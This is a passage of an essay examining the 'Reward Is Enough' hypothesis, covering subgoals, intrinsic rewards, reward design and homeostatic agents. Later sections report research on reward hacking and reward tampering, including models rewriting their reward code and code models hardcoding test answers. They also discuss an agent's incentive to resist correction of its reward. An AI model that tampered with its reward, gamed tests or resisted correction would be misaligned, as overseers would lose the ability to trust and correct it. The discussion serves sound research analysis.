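Tides and tax law are subgoals here because they matter to the collector only as a way to get pebbles. An agent pursues a final concern for its own sake. One way to tell them apart is to break the link with pebbles and see what the agent does. Suppose low tide has an estimated value of 10 because it always led to pebbles, and then the council clears the beach. Under the temporal-difference rule with a step size of ½, the value falls to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 over the next three low tides, and the collector soon stops going. A person who first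 studied tides to find pebbles might keep studying them after the pebbles are gone. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy, and gave the example of a former sailor who still longs for the sea.

An artificial agent can end up in a similar state by accident. If the collector had stopped learning before the council cleared the beach, it would have kept going there, much as the CoinRun agents kept running to the wall. But further reward would correct this. So a fixed reward can leave an agent with goals that nobody intended, but it gives the agent no reason to keep them.

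Subgoals are enough for a great many unforeseen problems, because almost anything in the human world can affect the supply of pebbles. If a flood closes the road to the beach, for example, the pebble collector has a reason to learn about floods, even though nobody thought of floods when choosing its reward.

Some things don't, though. If the quarry poisons a well and the people who drink from it have no influence on the collector's business, the collector has no reason to find out. This looks like a lack of concern and not of competence, since it might be perfectly able to clean the well if pebbles depended on it. (Some critics go further and argue that only living agents can deal with problems that no one has defined.)

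The collector has a harder time with things that affect pebbles so indirectly that no one could tell beforehand. Electric motors, for example, would be very useful in a quarry, but a collector in 1821 that studied only what seemed likely to yield pebbles would have had little reason to experiment with wires and magnets, as Michael Faraday did. An agent may therefore need to pursue some things as if they were final concerns, even if they all ultimately serve one reward. Researchers have tried several ways of building agents whose goals change, and each keeps some fixed criterion that governs those goals.

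### Subgoals that the agent sets itself

Reinforcement learning researchers call a way of behaving, together with a rule for when to stop, an option. "Walk until you reach the beach" is one. To learn useful options, an agent needs subtasks to practise on, and researchers have often used ones that ignore the main reward, such as taking the shortest path to a doorway. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the main reward and add a bonus for stopping where some feature of the situation is present. Leaving out the discount, the agent maximises

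rewards on the way + estimated value of the stopping point + (b − w) × x

Here x is how strongly the feature is present, and w is the feature's current weight in the agent's value estimates. The bonus weight b is one of the highest values w reaches.

For the pebble collector, the feature might be "on the beach at low tide". Its weight is high after a storm has washed up new pebbles and low the rest of the time. The bonus makes the agent practise getting there on other days, so that after a storm it already knows how. The agent will also pick up any pebbles on the way, because it still receives the ordinary reward.

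Sutton and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with two rooms and a hallway between them. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal in the far room and lost 1 for each step in a grey field on the direct route to the hallway. With the hallway as the feature and a bonus weight of 1, the agent learned an option that went around the field, which made planning much faster. A shortest-path option that ignored the reward led straight through the field, and planning with it was slower than planning with single steps alone.

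The method fails if the bonus is too large. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps, 3 of them in the field, while the detour takes 12, and the discount is 0.99. With a bonus weight of 1, the direct route is worth about −2 and the detour about 0.9. With a bonus weight of 100, they are worth about 92 and 90, because delaying such a large bonus by six steps loses more reward than crossing the field. In Sutton and colleagues' grid, the agent likewise took the shortest path to the hallway at a weight of 100, because the subgoal's bonus outweighed the reward it was meant to help the agent obtain.

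In a larger grid with four rooms, planning was faster at first with these options than with three other kinds, although planning with single steps alone ended up slightly ahead by the same measure. But in both grids, the researchers had chosen the hallways as the features. They acknowledge that their method reduces discovering options to deciding which features to pursue.

Sutton's OaK architecture (short for "options and knowledge") is supposed to make this decision itself. According to MIT CSAIL, the agent creates a new feature, poses the subproblem of achieving it, learns to solve that subproblem, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with the model. It can then build more abstract features from the existing ones and repeat the process.

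The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton argued an intelligent agent has to set its own subproblems because nobody could build in all the possible ones. He illustrated this with a video of a baby going from toy to toy and trying to make a sound happen again. He also admitted that he can't yet show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because neural networks that keep learning tend to forget what they learned earlier or lose the ability to learn new things.

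OaK's fixed criterion is the reward. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, the reward hypothesis is one of OaK's three core principles. The baby is an odd illustration of an agent pursuing reward, because it shakes the toy without any sign that doing so will get it fed. Evolution may well have made babies playful because play helps them later, but the baby doesn't have to know that or learn it from reward.

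Other recent systems also derive subgoals from a goal that someone has fixed. The algorithm in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) starts with a target goal and waits until the agent's existing skills for reaching it have stopped improving. If none of them works well enough, it uses a language model to generate a condition to achieve first. For example, a collector that couldn't get into a locked shed might receive the subgoal of holding the key.

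Agents also need to combine the skills they have learned. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a system that did better against unfamiliar opponents by recombining familiar responses, but its designers had fixed the number of responses. An agent that keeps learning must also combine its skills while they are changing.

### Rewards for learning something

An agent can also receive an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience rather than from progress on a task. The simplest kind rewards surprise, measured by how badly the agent predicted what it saw. An agent rewarded this way gets stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the static and so keeps receiving reward for watching.

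It works better to reward learning. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues propose a quantity they call interactivity in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). In practice, they measure it roughly as

prediction error of a copy that stops learning − prediction error of the agent that keeps learning

With static, the copy and the learner might both have an error of 0.9, so the reward is 0. On a beach that the agent knows well, both might have an error of 0.1, and the reward is also 0. On an unfamiliar beach, the copy might have an error of 0.8 and the learner 0.3, so the reward is 0.5. The agent is therefore drawn to whatever it can learn but hasn't learned yet.

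This criterion can reward an agent for learning things that are not worth knowing. A telephone directory would provide a large reward on the second reading, because the learner could predict the numbers but the copy could not. Current methods also struggle to sustain the reward. In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, deep nonlinear networks, the kind most AI systems use, had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear networks sustained more of it as they got bigger.

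The best argument for rewarding novelty is that rewarding progress towards a goal can be misleading. In an experiment published in 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze where the most direct-looking routes were dead ends. Only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze when they selected robots for ending up close to the exit, compared with 39 of 40 when they selected robots for ending up somewhere new. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* proposes novelty search as a complement to maximising reward. But the maze was small, so a robot that kept reaching new places would soon reach the exit, whereas an agent in a larger world could keep doing new but useless things indefinitely. The researchers had also chosen what counted as novel, which was a new final position.

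The hypothesis can accommodate intrinsic rewards. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues allow the agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal. A designer might make the pebble collector curious because curious collectors find more pebbles in the long run.

A curious collector's final concern would be learning, which its designer gave it, and the tides would still be a means to that. It would keep studying tides after the council had cleared the beach, so its interest in them seems to pass the test for a final concern, but it would stop once it had learned all it could about them.

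### Agents that invent goals

In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues call agents that generate and pursue their own goals "autotelic" (from the Greek for "self" and "goal"). They define a goal as a description paired with a function that checks whether the agent has achieved it. The agent picks a goal, tries to achieve it, uses the function to reward itself, and updates its policy.

In IMAGINE, an earlier system by Colas and colleagues, a simulated partner described in simple sentences what the agent had just done. The agent learned what the sentences meant, then recombined their words into goals it had never heard.

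An agent that can invent goals also needs a way to choose among them, since most will be too easy or impossible. A common method is to favour goals on which the agent's success rate is changing:

probability of choosing goal i = |change in success rate on i| / total of these changes over all goals

Suppose the pebble collector has invented three goals in which it skips a pebble across water. Its success rate has risen from 90% to 92% at 3 skips and from 30% to 50% at 10 skips, and has stayed at 0% at 100 skips. It will choose these goals 9%, 91% and 0% of the time, respectively. The formula uses the size of the change, not its direction, so if the agent starts to forget how to make 3 skips, it will practise them again. In practice, agents also choose a goal at random now and then, in case an impossible one has become possible.

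None of this has anything to do with collecting pebbles, and skipping them even loses some. Autotelic agents therefore come closer to having new final concerns than agents that derive subgoals from a reward. But they drop each goal when their success rate levels off, whereas a person who loves skipping stones doesn't stop after getting good at it. Their lasting preference is for goals that they are getting better or worse at.

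The source of the goals also limits these agents. IMAGINE can only recombine words its partner has used. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) prompts a language model to design problems for an agent that is building a model of its world. A problem may test a hypothesis, build a skill or lead to a discovery. But the language model must choose objects from a list, state the goal in terms the agent's model already contains, and explain how the problem serves the agent's current "strategic intent".

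Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025) report one of the clearest results on self-generated problems in *Absolute Zero*. They trained a language model to set itself programming puzzles and solve them. In some puzzles it had to predict a program's output, in others to find an input that would produce a given output, and in others to write a program from examples. A computer ran the programs to check the answers. For setting a puzzle, the model received a reward of

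1 − (share of attempts that solved it)

or 0 if every attempt failed. If 2 of 8 attempts succeeded, the reward was 0.75, and if all 8 did, it was 0. The best puzzles were therefore those that the model could only just solve.

The researchers gave the model no human-written puzzles during this training. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write code. Training raised its average accuracy by 5.0 percentage points to 61.6% on three programming benchmarks, and by 15.2 points to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. The gain in mathematics is more interesting because none of the puzzles were mathematics problems as such. So a model can create useful practice problems for itself, and what it learns from them can carry over to problems it didn't create.

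Still, the researchers had fixed the three kinds of puzzle, the programming language, and the formula for a good puzzle, and the model started with everything it had learned from human text. The result shows that a fixed criterion can produce a long series of new subgoals, but not that the model came to care about anything beyond the criterion. The formula also rewards puzzles that are hard to solve because they are needlessly convoluted.

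### A reward that adapts to its user

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, new goals come from the user. A neural network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. The network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or from exam results if the user asks for help learning Spanish.

The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the network uses these reports to adjust how it combines the measurements. Suppose the reward at first depends mostly on steps. The assistant gets its user to walk 15,000 steps a day, but the walks start at five in the morning, and the user reports being exhausted and unhappy. The network then gives sleep more weight. The agent learns from thousands of measurements, while the user needs to give only a few opinions.

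This arrangement makes it easy to give the agent a new goal, and the agent may then need to learn about things that were irrelevant before, such as Spanish verbs. But the network can compute a reward only from what the system measures. If the early walks are spoiling the user's marriage, the heart rate and step count don't show it directly, and the agent will learn of it only if the user says so. The fixed criterion is the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the user's feedback can be viewed as the agent's single overall reward, with the changing reward as a means of maximising it.

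Researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, object that an adaptive reward leaves open what the agent will come to want. They argue that every reward combining heart rate, sleep and steps may allow the agent to score well in some undesirable way, such as nagging the user into quitting their job to exercise. Adjusting the weights only produces another such combination. Rewarding the user's satisfaction has the same problem, since an agent can raise it by flattery.

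The deeper part of the objection would apply even if the reward were exactly right. An agent doesn't know the reward for something it has never done, so it judges a new plan by values it learned from past rewards. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, although it would feel extremely rewarding, because they judge the plan by what they value now. Refusing is good for them, but a designer who had counted on the reward to determine their behaviour would have been wrong. The CoinRun experiments showed that learned values can also differ from the reward in a much simpler agent. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its critic assigned high value to the wall.

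Silver and Sutton could reply that the user's feedback corrects such errors. But feedback is enough only when the user can live with the mistake, as with a bad cake recipe or a week of early walks, and not when a plan does irreversible harm. An agent that is good at planning may also have a reason to avoid correction. If it currently values steps, it will expect fewer of them after its user shifts the reward towards sleep, so the change is a loss by its current values.

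This objection seems right about the current proposal, which says that the reward function can correct misalignment but doesn't explain how it would recognise a plan that no one has tried. Some of the researchers who make the objection also expect such agents to be ruthless by default. That prediction is harder to assess, because no one has built a powerful agent whose motives come almost entirely from rewards of this kind. Either way, an adaptive reward may well lead to new concerns, but they needn't be the ones that the user or designer intended.

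### Learning that stops

In "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning", Abel and colleagues argue that the field's habits get in the way of agents that keep developing. They mainly criticize the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. Researchers tend to think about backgammon, Go and Atari games in this way. Abel and colleagues trace the habit to the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, in which the next situation and reward depend only on the current situation and action. Every such process has at least one best policy that never needs to change, so an agent that finds this policy has nothing left to learn.

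Abel and colleagues prefer to treat learning as adaptation, in which agents keep improving without ever reaching a final solution. They admit that this leaves open questions, such as how to measure progress when there is no best solution to compare an agent with. They also object that the field has standard models of the environment but no standard model of the agent. Without a fuller account of what an agent is, it is hard to determine which new concerns would be the agent's own.

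The criticism applies to much of the research that "Reward Is Enough" cites, but less to its hypothesis, because Silver and colleagues expect an agent to keep learning throughout its life. In "Three Dogmas", Abel and colleagues quote a similar remark from Sutton's own textbook, that an agent always tries to increase its reward but need never reach the maximum. They think reinforcement learning could become a complete framework for studying intelligent agents if researchers gave up the habit.

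In a 2024 paper on open-endedness, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to define what such agents should achieve. They call a system open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Its products are novel if, however many the observer has seen, later ones will be harder to predict than earlier ones, and learnable if seeing more of them makes later ones easier to predict.

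A system's inventions are novel if someone who has studied the earlier ones predicts later ones less accurately the further ahead they are. For example, a person who has studied the first 10 might predict the 20th with an error of 3 and the 40th with an error of 5. The inventions are also learnable if studying more of them improves the predictions, as when the same person studies the first 30 and can then predict the 40th with an error of 2. Television static isn't learnable, and a machine that keeps making the same cup produces nothing novel.

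Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, because its play surprised experts who could then learn from it. That supports Silver and colleagues, since AlphaGo's reward never changed. But AlphaGo produced only ways of playing Go. Under the definition of open-endedness, the observer also decides which differences count, so the system doesn't have to be interested in anything, let alone acquire a concern.

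### The big world hypothesis

According to Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. This is the best reply that defenders of a fixed reward have to the objection that learning must end. Suppose the pebble collector can remember the tides and currents of only 10 beaches on a coast with 1,000. With a fixed policy, it will do well on a few beaches or passably on many. It can do better by learning about the beaches it is near and forgetting the ones it has left, so it never finishes learning even though its reward stays the same.

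*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a good test environment for continual learning, greater capacity should always help an agent by a worthwhile amount, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. These are requirements for a simulator, so they don't show that the real world has either property for any given reward.

Lewandowski and colleagues go further by treating the agent as part of the environment, like a small computer running inside a much larger one. Such an agent is always smaller than its world, however much capacity its designers give it. They also show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But this result is for agents that seek interactivity, a reward for continuing to learn, so it doesn't follow that an agent collecting pebbles would have to learn forever.

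Some rewards don't require endless learning. If the pebble collector found a cove where the sea washed up as many pebbles as the collector could carry, every day and in the same place, it could learn the routine and then stop learning. An agent might even seek out such a place, or make one, because a small and predictable world is easier for a small agent to manage. The kitchen robot that locks everyone out does this. So a fixed reward requires endless learning only if the agent can't get the reward by retreating to a simple part of the world. Competition would often prevent such a retreat, since other collectors would find the cove too.

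Not everyone accepts that the world will remain too big for an agent to learn fully. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models converge on the same picture of reality as they improve. If that is right, agents trained in a good enough learned simulator might be ready for the real world from the start. But the simulator would have to include other agents, and Sutton argued at MIT that another mind is as complex as one's own. A collector whose rivals are also learning can't finish learning about them.

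The big world reply also depends on agents that can learn for a whole lifetime, which neural networks currently do badly. Sutton said in the same lecture, according to The Tech, that the field has needed reliable continual learning for 40 years. He is more optimistic in the podcast with Sequoia Capital, where he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia's summary. Even if it were cured, the collector would only remember tides and tax law better. It would still forget them once they stopped leading to pebbles and it needed the space for something else.

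## Where the reward comes from and whose goal it sets

The pebble collector receives +1 for each round pebble because Silver and colleagues stipulated it. In a real agent, something has to determine what earns reward, such as a designer, evolution or the needs of a body. The source affects how fast the agent learns and whether the goal is in any sense its own.

### The boundary between agent and environment

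Since "Reward Is Enough" treats everything except the decision-maker as environment, whatever computes the reward lies outside the agent, even if it is a squirrel's own stomach. Drawing the line there has practical advantages. An agent can't give itself reward simply by deciding that it has done well. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, adds that an external reward allows researchers to compare agents fairly. If each kitchen robot judged cleanliness for itself, the one with the lowest standards would get the best score. (A robot may still be able to tamper with its reward, because a dirt detector is part of the environment and the robot can reach it.)

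But an inspector's score and a feeling of hunger fall on the same side of this boundary, since both reach the agent as numbers from outside. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the usual picture "seriously misleading" for animals, whose bodies generate their own reward signals, for example in the dopamine system. They divide the environment into an external part, such as trees and nuts, and an internal part, which is all of the animal except the part that makes decisions. All rewards then come from inside the animal but outside the agent.

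The source of the reward signal doesn't determine whose goal it sets, though. Even if the dirt detector is inside the kitchen robot, the signal still serves the owners' wish for a clean kitchen.

Satinder Singh later co-wrote "Reward Is Enough", which cites his work in a footnote allowing an agent's internal reward to differ from the design goal. The one-sentence footnote doesn't explain how to find an internal reward that serves the goal, though finding one is much of the work in practice.

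### Rewards chosen by designers

OpenAI had to design a reward for OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. The program made about 20,000 decisions per game, whereas a game of Go lasts about 150 moves. Berner, Brockman and colleagues wanted to maximise the chance of winning, but the reward they maximised also included signals such as collecting resources and characters dying (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They designed this reward at the start of the project, using team members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

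OpenAI also tried rewarding an agent only for winning and penalising it only for losing. In a passage that Mathewson quotes, the team reports that this agent "trained an order of magnitude slower" and stopped improving for a while midway. If the same ratio held for OpenAI Five's full 180-day run, training with the simpler reward would have taken about five years.

The extra signals help because an agent that learns only whether it won has to work out which of its 20,000 decisions affected the result. A reward for collecting gold signals within seconds that gold matters. The designers had therefore already done part of the work of identifying what was relevant. They did more of it by giving the program about 16,000 selected values at each step instead of the pixels on the screen, and by using hand-written rules for the order in which heroes bought items.

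This result is awkward for the suggestion in "Reward Is Enough" that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust to the nature of the reward signal". Silver and colleagues can reply that the agent rewarded only for winning did learn, because the game requires much the same skills either way, and that they never promised it would learn quickly. This reply defends their hypothesis about what abilities are for, but it does less to support their conjecture that trial and error will produce general intelligence in practice, because training that takes ten times as long may never be finished. The difference could be larger in richer worlds. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles founded a corporation to collect them, the first pebble might take years to arrive, and until then the agent would get no reward to indicate that founding it was a good idea.

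Extra reward signals can also pull an agent away from what its designers want. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes agents for a simpler strategy game that receive 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit they produce and 1 for each unit of resources they harvest. Three extra combat units therefore earn more than a win, so an agent might do better by delaying a win to build them. The paper acknowledges that agents can collect more reward by doing things other than winning outright. A much larger reward for winning would fix the incentive, but the researchers avoided it because very large rewards seemed to make learning worse. Berner and colleagues subtracted the opposing team's reward from the agent's own, so that two teams building up resources at the same rate would gain nothing by it.

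Sony's program for the racing game Gran Turismo had a similar problem. Mathewson recounts that its designers rewarded progress around the track, and the program learned to follow a fast opponent without risking a collision. They then added a reward for overtaking. Throughout these revisions, the designers compared the program's behaviour with an idea of good racing that no version of the reward fully captured.

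Mathewson concludes that rewards come from humans. This is true even in Go, where someone had to choose a rule that let a computer score a finished board. Newer methods learn a reward from expert demonstrations or people's ratings, but the reward still reflects human preferences. He worries that reinforcement learning won't work in the real world if a person has to define the reward for every new task. He suggests that evolution might define rewards instead, though it could take a long time.

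### Rewards selected by evolution

Evolution can only favour squirrels whose immediate rewards tend to lead to more descendants, because a squirrel gets no feedback after each nut on whether it will now leave more. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for a signal that substitutes for natural selection in this way. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, so the taste selects against eating it before the poison can kill the animal.

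Singh and colleagues tested which rewards would make good substitutes. Their simulated agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and these corners stayed the same throughout an agent's life but varied between lives. Eating removed hunger for one step. After the agent drank, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and the agent couldn't eat while thirsty.

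The agent's fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly. The researchers then tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The agents learned from these rewards over lives of 75,000 steps, and the researchers measured their fitness. The best reward function was:

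| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore did better by 0.04 at each step if it wasn't thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst in this way. The penalty had to be about right, because agents with a large one avoided thirst so well that they didn't eat often enough. (The table also gives a fed agent more for being thirsty, but agents were fed so rarely that this may not mean much.)

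With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for food could have learned that water matters, because its learning method eventually finds the best behaviour for any reward in a world like this. But its life was too short. The thirst penalty gave it that knowledge at birth, and the knowledge was true in every world it might be born into. It still had to learn where the water was, since that differed from one world to the next. It seems sensible for evolution to supply the kinds of thing that always matter and for learning to supply the local details.

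A second experiment produced something like play. Two boxes contained food that escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward while a box was half open. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready to eat the food when it appeared. Sutton's baby may have inherited a reward of this kind.

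These results support the idea that an internal reward can differ from the goal it serves. They also show that the choice of reward can matter a lot, since the same learner in the same small world did well with some rewards and badly with others. However, a computer tried all the candidate rewards, and those in the first experiment could depend only on hunger and thirst. The researchers had already put thirst on the list of things a reward could depend on, much as OpenAI's team had put gold on its list.

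### Rewards computed from bodily need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a way to compute a reward from an animal's hunger and other bodily needs. Homeostasis is the regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity has a set point, its ideal value, and the animal's drive is its distance from the set points. The reward is the fall in this distance:

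reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose a squirrel's energy has a set point of 10 and a meal adds 3. At energy 4, the meal reduces its distance from the set point from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. At energy 9, the meal takes the squirrel past the set point to 12, so the distance rises from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1.

In this simple version, a meal is worth 3 at energy 4 and also at energy 7, although the squirrel is much hungrier at 4. Keramati and Gutkin therefore add exponents to the drive. If the drive is the square of the distance, the meal is worth 36 − 9 = 27 at energy 4 and only 9 at energy 7. The exponents can also make one need reduce the importance of another. Suppose the drive is √(hunger⁴ + thirst⁴), where each is a distance from its set point. The same meal, which removes a hunger of 3, is then worth 9 to a squirrel with no thirst but only about 1.1 to one with a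 thirst of 6.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts the future. With steps of equal length, the proof is short. Call the distance D₀ now, D₁ after one step, and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

which equals

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The squirrel can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by making the later distances small. Suppose it starts at a distance of 6. With γ = 0.9, going to 3 and then to 0 gives a return of 5.7, while starving until the distance is 9 and then eating until it is 0 gives 5.1. Without discounting, both give 6, so the squirrel has no reason to avoid starving first.

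Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount. That is less convincing, because the need for discounting comes from defining reward as a *change* in distance from the set point. Penalizing the distance itself at each step would keep an animal near its set point over a fixed lifetime without any discounting.

The theory explains well how a neutral cue can become relevant to a body. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals got the same signal every day before an injection of alcohol, which lowered their temperature. Over eight days, the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

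An animal has to estimate a meal's effect before digesting it, and the theory assumes that it does so largely by taste. So even this reward depends on an estimate of how well the food meets the need, and Keramati and Gutkin use errors in that estimate to explain why animals overeat very tasty food.

Need can also change behaviour faster than learning from reward allows. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported that rats that had only found a salty liquid disgusting approached the lever associated with it as soon as they were short of salt. Nothing good had followed that lever before, so the rats would have stayed away if they had relied on a value learned from past rewards. A homeostatic theory can explain this only if the animal also knows what the lever leads to and can work out what that would be worth now.

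More recent programs combine homeostatic rewards with deep neural networks. In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues reported that simulated agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state, and that rewarding agents for bringing that state closer to its set point worked better than the other homeostatic rewards they tried. They also trained agents that learned from images, and found that the parts of a scene that most influenced one of these agents were connected to its survival. So a program's needs can direct its attention. But the researchers chose the needs and the set points, much as the owners of the kitchen robot chose cleanliness.

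### Whether a trained agent wants its reward

An agent may not want the reward it is trained with, whatever the source of that reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people confuse a signal that shapes an agent with what the agent pursues. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A kitchen robot of this kind would cover its dirt detector if that produced a perfect score, and wouldn't clean if a broken detector meant it got no reward for cleaning.

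Turner's argument depends on how training works. When DeepSeek's R1-Zero got a hard problem right, the training program used the reward to calculate how much to increase the probability of that answer. The model never received the reward as input. (In the formal set-up of "Reward Is Enough", reward is one of the agent's observations, but in practice many agents never observe it.) Training strengthens whatever in the network produced the rewarded action. If the kitchen robot washed a plate because it detected egg on it, training makes the robot more likely to respond to egg. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the robot already had them and they contributed to what it did.

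He compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, which were probably about the friends and the way to the restaurant. Someone who went because the pizza would activate their reward circuitry would become more interested in reward, but few people go for that reason.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in a comment on the essay. He expects that once a system understands its situation well, training will tend to select for choosing actions that lead to reward over trying to complete the task. This happens whenever the two require different actions, because the first then earns more reward. If the detector can't see behind the fridge, a robot that cares about the detector can skip that spot and earn more elsewhere, while a robot that cares about cleanliness spends time there for no reward. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden,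 adds that such differences are probably always present when people's ratings determine the reward. Steven Byrnes takes a position in between, that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. A robot might come to care about clean plates early on and then deliberately avoid experiences that would change this.

Byrnes's version seems the most defensible, because much depends on the algorithm. A program like MuZero chooses its moves by predicting reward and value, so reward is part of the decision, though the predictions can be wrong. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online forum question, reports that the writer Gwern made this objection about a broad range of algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning from a model.

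Later evidence is mixed. Language models trained to write code sometimes type in the answers that the tests expect instead of solving the problem. This earns reward without completing the task, but a model whose goal was to pass the tests, not to get reward, would do the same. A 2024 Anthropic experiment addresses Turner's question more directly. The researchers trained models on tasks in which gaming the score increased their reward, then gave them access to the code that computed it. The models rewrote that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

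Turner counts this in his favour, and it does suggest that a liking for reward itself doesn't appear easily. But a low rate is only mildly reassuring, because a rare behaviour can become common if it earns a lot of reward, as checking did in R1-Zero. Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce reward optimisers.

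The dispute matters for relevance because two robots with the same reward and the same training record could notice different things in a new kitchen. A robot that wants reward would see a smear on the detector's lens as an opportunity, while one that wants clean plates would see a fault to report. This is consistent with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because reward would still explain why both robots learned to see dirt. But "maximising reward" might then describe only how a robot was trained, not what it cares about now.

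### Whether an internal need is a stake

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think AI research has neglected the question of whose goals a machine pursues. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they propose that an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself, as living things do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think a machine that could sense its own vulnerability would act to reduce threats to its existence. It would need something like feelings, meaning signals that part of it needs repair. Soft robotics could provide a suitable body, and deep learning could help the robot interpret its internal state.

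Silver and colleagues could welcome a robot that tries to preserve itself, since they mention battery life and survival as single goals that might require a wide range of abilities. To them, self-preservation is one more reward. Man and Damasio hope for a machine that might also care about what it does.

A number called "energy" in a program isn't enough to make the goal the agent's own. If a programmer renamed it "score", the program would run exactly as before. The designer chose the set point of 10 just as they chose the +1 for a pebble, and has only moved the goal inside the agent.

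A simulated squirrel at its set point has a distance of 0, so by the formula above it can expect a return of at most 0, and less if it will ever be hungry again. If the program stops when the squirrel dies, dying at once has a return of 0, so the squirrel would maximise its return by dying while it was full. A designer can prevent this by penalising death or treating it as a very large distance from the set point, but then death is bad for the squirrel only because the designer made it so.

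A defender of reward can answer that real squirrels didn't choose their set points either. Natural selection gave them hunger and thirst, just as the search through 3,240 reward functions gave the simulated agents a thirst penalty. If a goal from outside can't be an agent's own, then a squirrel's hunger isn't its own. This is a good reply to objections based on where the goal came from.

It doesn't answer those whose argument relies on what happens when the agent fails. If a programmer deletes the energy variable, along with the rule that stops the program when it reaches zero, the simulated squirrel no longer needs anything. If a real squirrel loses its sense of hunger, it still needs food and will probably starve sooner, because hunger only signals a need that exists anyway. Heylighen traces value to the fact that an organism must keep producing its own parts or die. He argues that language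 models have no such drive and that their goals come from what users ask for.

Man and Damasio's soft robot would fall between these cases. If its skin tore, the tear would exist whether or not a sensor detected it, so its damage signals would be about something real. A kitchen robot with a flat battery also really stops, although it works again once someone charges it. But if the soft robot's owners patched and charged it every night, it would not have to make its own skin or find its own electricity, and it could ignore a tear until morning.

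## Whether relevance requires the agent to care

Some philosophers and biologists argue that a system with nothing to lose can't tell what is relevant, however well someone designs its reward. A wild squirrel does have something to lose, because if its skin tears, it has no owner to patch it.

### Haugeland and Dreyfus

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, connects the remark with Martin Heidegger's view that care is the basic character of human life. To care in this sense is to find that some people, projects and things matter and others don't. It needn't involve kindness, and Rousse gives the example of drug cartels, which care about their business.

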